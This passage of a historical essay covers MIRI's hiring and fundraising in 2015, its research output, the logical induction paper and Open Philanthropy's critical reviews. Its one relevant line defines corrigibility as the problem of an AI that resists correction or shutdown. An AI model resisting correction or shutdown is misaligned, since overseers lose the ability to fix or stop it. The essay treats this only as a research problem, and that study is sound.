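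MIRI also hired Mihály Bárász, who had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he put off joining until 2016. In a review of the year, Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer, credited the summer events with the job offers to Bárász and Garrabrant. But MIRI already knew both men, since Bárász had been at the first workshop in November 2012 and Garrabrant had visited in 2014. The events probably did more to help MIRI and its candidates decide. Garrabrant's route also looks much like the long trial that MIRI had recommended in its 2012 essay on recruitment.

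The summer fundraiser tied money directly to the size of the team. MIRI (2015) set five targets, each of the first three with enough in reserve for a year's operations:

- $250,000 would pay for one to three more researchers, for a total of six to eight.
- $500,000 would allow a team of about ten.
- $1.5 million would pay for someone to recruit top mathematicians around the world, and for better job offers.
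- $3 million would strengthen MIRI's basic operations and pay for experiments in how to run a research team.
- $6 million would start new teams with quite different approaches to alignment.

The appeal raised $632,011, MIRI's largest total up to then. Earlier gifts and grants had covered Taylor and one other new fellow, due in September. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) attributed the hiring of Garrabrant and Bárász to the fundraiser and the summer workshops. MIRI also began to pay its research associates, who worked from other institutions and had mostly been unpaid. Demski was one of them, as was Garrabrant until he joined the staff.

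MIRI began 2015 with three researchers: Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. It added four and lost Soares to management, so it ended the year with six. That was the low end of the hiring range for its first fundraising target, although donations had passed the second. MIRI had planned to reach ten over the following year, so December was too early to call this a failure. But Malo Bourgon reported that MIRI slowed its hiring in the first half of 2016 while its new hires settled in. More money would not have sped that up.

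The $500,000 target had also included a visiting scholar program. MIRI proposed to pay professors' summer salaries while they worked with its researchers on shared interests, and to invite a few graduate students or postdocs each summer. This was close to what Karnofsky had wanted in 2013, and it would have given newcomers the time MIRI thought they needed. With help from its research advisers, MIRI turned the plan into a three-week series of talks and workshops in 2016. More than fifty researchers came, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, but they stayed for less time than the visiting scholars would have.

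## Research output before and after the hires

MIRI counted 10 technical papers and reports for 2013, the year of the workshops, and 14 for 2014, when Fallenstein and Soares joined. The two totals are hard to compare, so the 40 percent increase may not mean that output grew by that much.

### Counting papers

Seven of the ten items from 2013 were the December workshop's reports, which MIRI called "uncommonly short." One of the fourteen from 2014 was a series of blog posts by Bensinger, which MIRI counted as a single semi-technical report.

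MIRI had also changed what it counted. Its review of 2013 listed twelve items for that year: seven workshop reports and five other papers. The later list of ten omits two of those papers, a short philosophical paper and LaVictoire's paper on cooperation between programs, although the list for 2014 includes a paper on the same kind of cooperation. If the two omitted papers are counted, output grew only slightly, from twelve items in 2013 to fourteen in 2014.

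The counts are also a poor guide to when the research happened. The staff spent part of 2014 writing up existing results, so some of that year's papers drew heavily on the workshops. However, the 2014 total leaves out a few papers that MIRI did not announce until 2015.

Unpublished work is harder still to judge. Muehlhauser felt that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. But he added that, with unpublished work included, Yudkowsky alone had achieved far more before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops did that year, a claim nobody outside MIRI could check.

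### The technical agenda

The new fellows' most distinctive contribution was the technical agenda, which MIRI released in late 2014 and early 2015. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the overview, and supporting papers covered individual problems in detail. The agenda covered how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to make it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and how to specify good goals. Most of the problems that Soares and Fallenstein considered ready for work concerned reliability, including those studied at the workshops.

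In *Introductions*, Soares reported that he had written a dozen papers in a little over a year, half of them as lead author. Six were for the agenda. He had also put together a research guide for students and attended six conferences. Few visitors would have done this much writing for MIRI in their spare time, and the writing addressed a complaint Muehlhauser had heard in 2013 that MIRI's work took too much effort to understand. Soares was an unusually productive writer, though, so it is less clear how far one can generalize from him.

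Soares noted that the agenda was cited extensively in the research priorities document accompanying the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI safety. This shows that people outside MIRI were using it, though MIRI had taken part in the conference that led to the letter.

### MIRI's verdict on 2015

In his review of 2015, Malo Bourgon separated that year's research from older work published that year. He listed nine papers on the agenda's problems that appeared in 2015, seven of which reported earlier research. Three of those seven had already counted toward MIRI's total for 2014. Another eight papers reported research from 2015 but were not formally published until 2016 or were still unpublished at the time of the review. Counting papers by publication date would therefore have credited the new team mostly with older work and left out most of its 2015 research.

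Bourgon also compared progress in each area with what MIRI had expected:

| Area | Expected progress | Actual progress, in MIRI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited |

He gave the expectations and the verdicts together after the year ended, so readers had to trust MIRI's account of what it had expected. But he admitted a disappointment in the review, and the individual results give some idea of what MIRI meant by "modest."

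Naturalized induction is the problem of how an AI should learn about a world that contains the AI itself. In the standard mathematical model of ideal prediction, Solomonoff induction, the predictor receives data from a world but is not part of it. A real AI runs on hardware that its own actions might damage or change. A related problem is that two equally powerful agents trying to predict each other would each have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano addressed this with a "reflective oracle," a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It avoids paradox by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Jan Leike, working with Taylor and Fallenstein, used the idea to solve the grain of truth problem in game theory, which is to find a large class of strategies such that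 players who expect their opponents to use strategies from the class will also use strategies from it.

In decision theory, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. This confirmed that realistic programs could cooperate as LaVictoire's idealized ones had in 2013. At the first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about using proof length to make sense of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Sam Eisenstat disproved it and then the revised version.

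Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent too clever to predict in detail. The Löbian obstacle is one of its problems. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, another research associate, worked on it in HOL, a computer system for checking proofs. They showed that it is possible to specify an infinite chain of reasoning systems, each of which trusts the next, as long as none can put off a task forever by passing it on. Their computer-checked proof was the first in MIRI's work on this subject.

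MIRI fell short on error tolerance. Most of its effort there went into corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Bourgon thought corrigibility might be harder than MIRI had supposed, or might have to wait for progress elsewhere. Value specification, the problem of giving an AI good goals, had been a low priority, and MIRI made little progress on it.

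MIRI's researchers and collaborators also wrote 139 posts in 2015 for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public discussion site that MIRI started that year. The site included much of the unpublished work of Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate who had developed a separate approach to logical uncertainty. Outsiders had no such view of unfinished research in 2013, so the post count can't show whether MIRI was doing more of it.

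### Garrabrant and logical induction

Bourgon thought that splitting logical uncertainty into two problems was probably the most important advance of 2015. This happened around the time Garrabrant joined the staff, after coming through the Summer Fellows program and working as a paid associate.

One of the two problems is to respect known logical relations. Even if you don't know what a long computation will output, you know it can't output both 3 and 7, so your probabilities for those two results should add up to no more than 1. The other problem is to learn from patterns. After seeing many digits of π, you should come to expect 3 and 8 to appear equally often, even without a proof.

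Garrabrant and his colleagues found one method for the pattern problem and another for respecting logical relations. The pattern problem is awkward because harder computations take longer, so the answers arrive later and later. A common way to combine forecasters is to give more weight to those with better records. But if a single coin toss determines a long run of answers, a forecaster who always says "heads" can build an excellent record from one lucky toss. The group's algorithm avoided overrating such forecasters, but only under strong assumptions, and it seemed incompatible with the method for respecting logical relations.

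*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Taylor, Critch, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, solved both problems with one rule. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, explained the rule by comparing beliefs to prices on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 percent, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly speaking, no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time. The rule covers only traders who can work out their trades reasonably quickly and who risk a limited amount of money.

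This handles logical relations. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the output is 3" and "the output is 7" at 60 cents each. A trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and would owe at most $1, because at most one of the statements is true. By repeating this on new computations, the trader could make as much money as she liked.

The same applies to patterns. Suppose the reasoner priced shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another, although only a tenth of the digits turned out to be 7s. A trader who kept selling these shares would make about 10 cents on each. A reasoner that no trader can exploit without limit must eventually stop making both kinds of mistake.

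The paper shows that such a reasoner exists by constructing one. For any trader, there are prices at which it would buy and sell nothing. The algorithm works through a list of all the relevant traders, combines more of them each day into a single "supertrader," and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. The resulting reasoner can recognize some patterns long before it can prove them. It also trusts its own reasoning to a considerable degree, which MIRI had been trying to achieve since the first workshop. But many of the guarantees apply only in the long run, so they don't establish how good the prices are on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

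*Logical Induction* is probably the best single piece of evidence that hiring helped. Three of its five authors were fellows whom MIRI had hired in 2015 and a fourth was MIRI's director, whereas the 2012 truth paper had come mostly from outsiders. Bourgon later recalled that Garrabrant had thought of logical induction on his walk to work. Still, Garrabrant had been thinking about logical uncertainty before MIRI employed him, and had co-written a paper on it in 2015. His case shows the value of spending a long time on a problem, but it is harder to say how much the job contributed.

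### What outsiders thought

The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky by then ran. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous eighteen months and reviewed five. Open Philanthropy asked that the selection favor newer staff because it wanted to know whether another new researcher would be likely to make valuable contributions. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

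Open Philanthropy had two of its four advisers review each of the four results MIRI had written up. The advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah. Christiano had thought about these topics longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, reviewed the same papers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

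They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research they might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. They thought the amount of research in the five results was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years.

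The individual assessments in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) were more varied. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper called it an important milestone and guessed that only about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main criticism was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. One adviser was also impressed by the mathematics but found the paper less promising than usual as safety research, because AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

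The two papers that led to logical induction got worse reviews. One reviewer of the paper on logical relations pointed out that its algorithm was extremely slow, and suspected that one could never tell how close its current estimate was to the final one. An adviser added that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake after more computation. This is a serious weakness if the system has to act today. One outside reviewer of the paper on patterns thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two." Another estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, and found gaps in the proof.

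In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) accepted many of these criticisms. He agreed that neither of the two papers was very compelling by itself. MIRI was interested in the clash between the obvious solutions to the two problems, which had led it to logical induction. It was not looking for practical algorithms, and chose problems that didn't suit the usual methods of computer science, hoping some would turn out to be easy. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning. He was much more pessimistic about this than the advisers.

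Soares had also made predictions before the reviews, which makes his reply more credible. He gave the paper on patterns an 8 percent chance of a "good" rating from an outside reviewer, and the paper on logical relations 20 percent. He was less accurate about the proof. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found more than typos in it, but later conceded that it was "a bit lax," and Taylor wrote clarifications to fill the gaps.

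The reviews are the closest thing to an independent test of the new researchers, and they were unfavorable overall. But they can't show whether hiring was a mistake, because nobody reviewed the 2013 workshop papers in the same way. Reviewers might have found those papers slow, abstract and remote from real AI systems too. The reviewers also read the two papers on logical uncertainty without seeing the result that MIRI thought justified them.

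Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because it had doubts about the research. It still made a grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and because MIRI's early work had drawn attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values.

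In 2017 Dewey explained his own doubts in more detail. Part of MIRI's research tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Dewey gave this work about a 10 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build safe AI, even if it reached maturity. He knew of no case in which such a description had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the approach, and he thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Still, a 10 percent chance was enough for him to want some of this research to continue, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for it.

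Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. The comparison explains why one might want to understand the principles first, but it doesn't show that MIRI's mathematics would supply the right ones.

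Later that year, Open Philanthropy increased its support, giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It did so largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Its advisers were still skeptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

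### After 2017

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed." His assessment did not cover the research of 2014 and 2015. MIRI kept supporting some of the older work on a smaller scale while it looked for better plans. In 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research could advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It planned to continue some technical research, along with studies to support its policy work.
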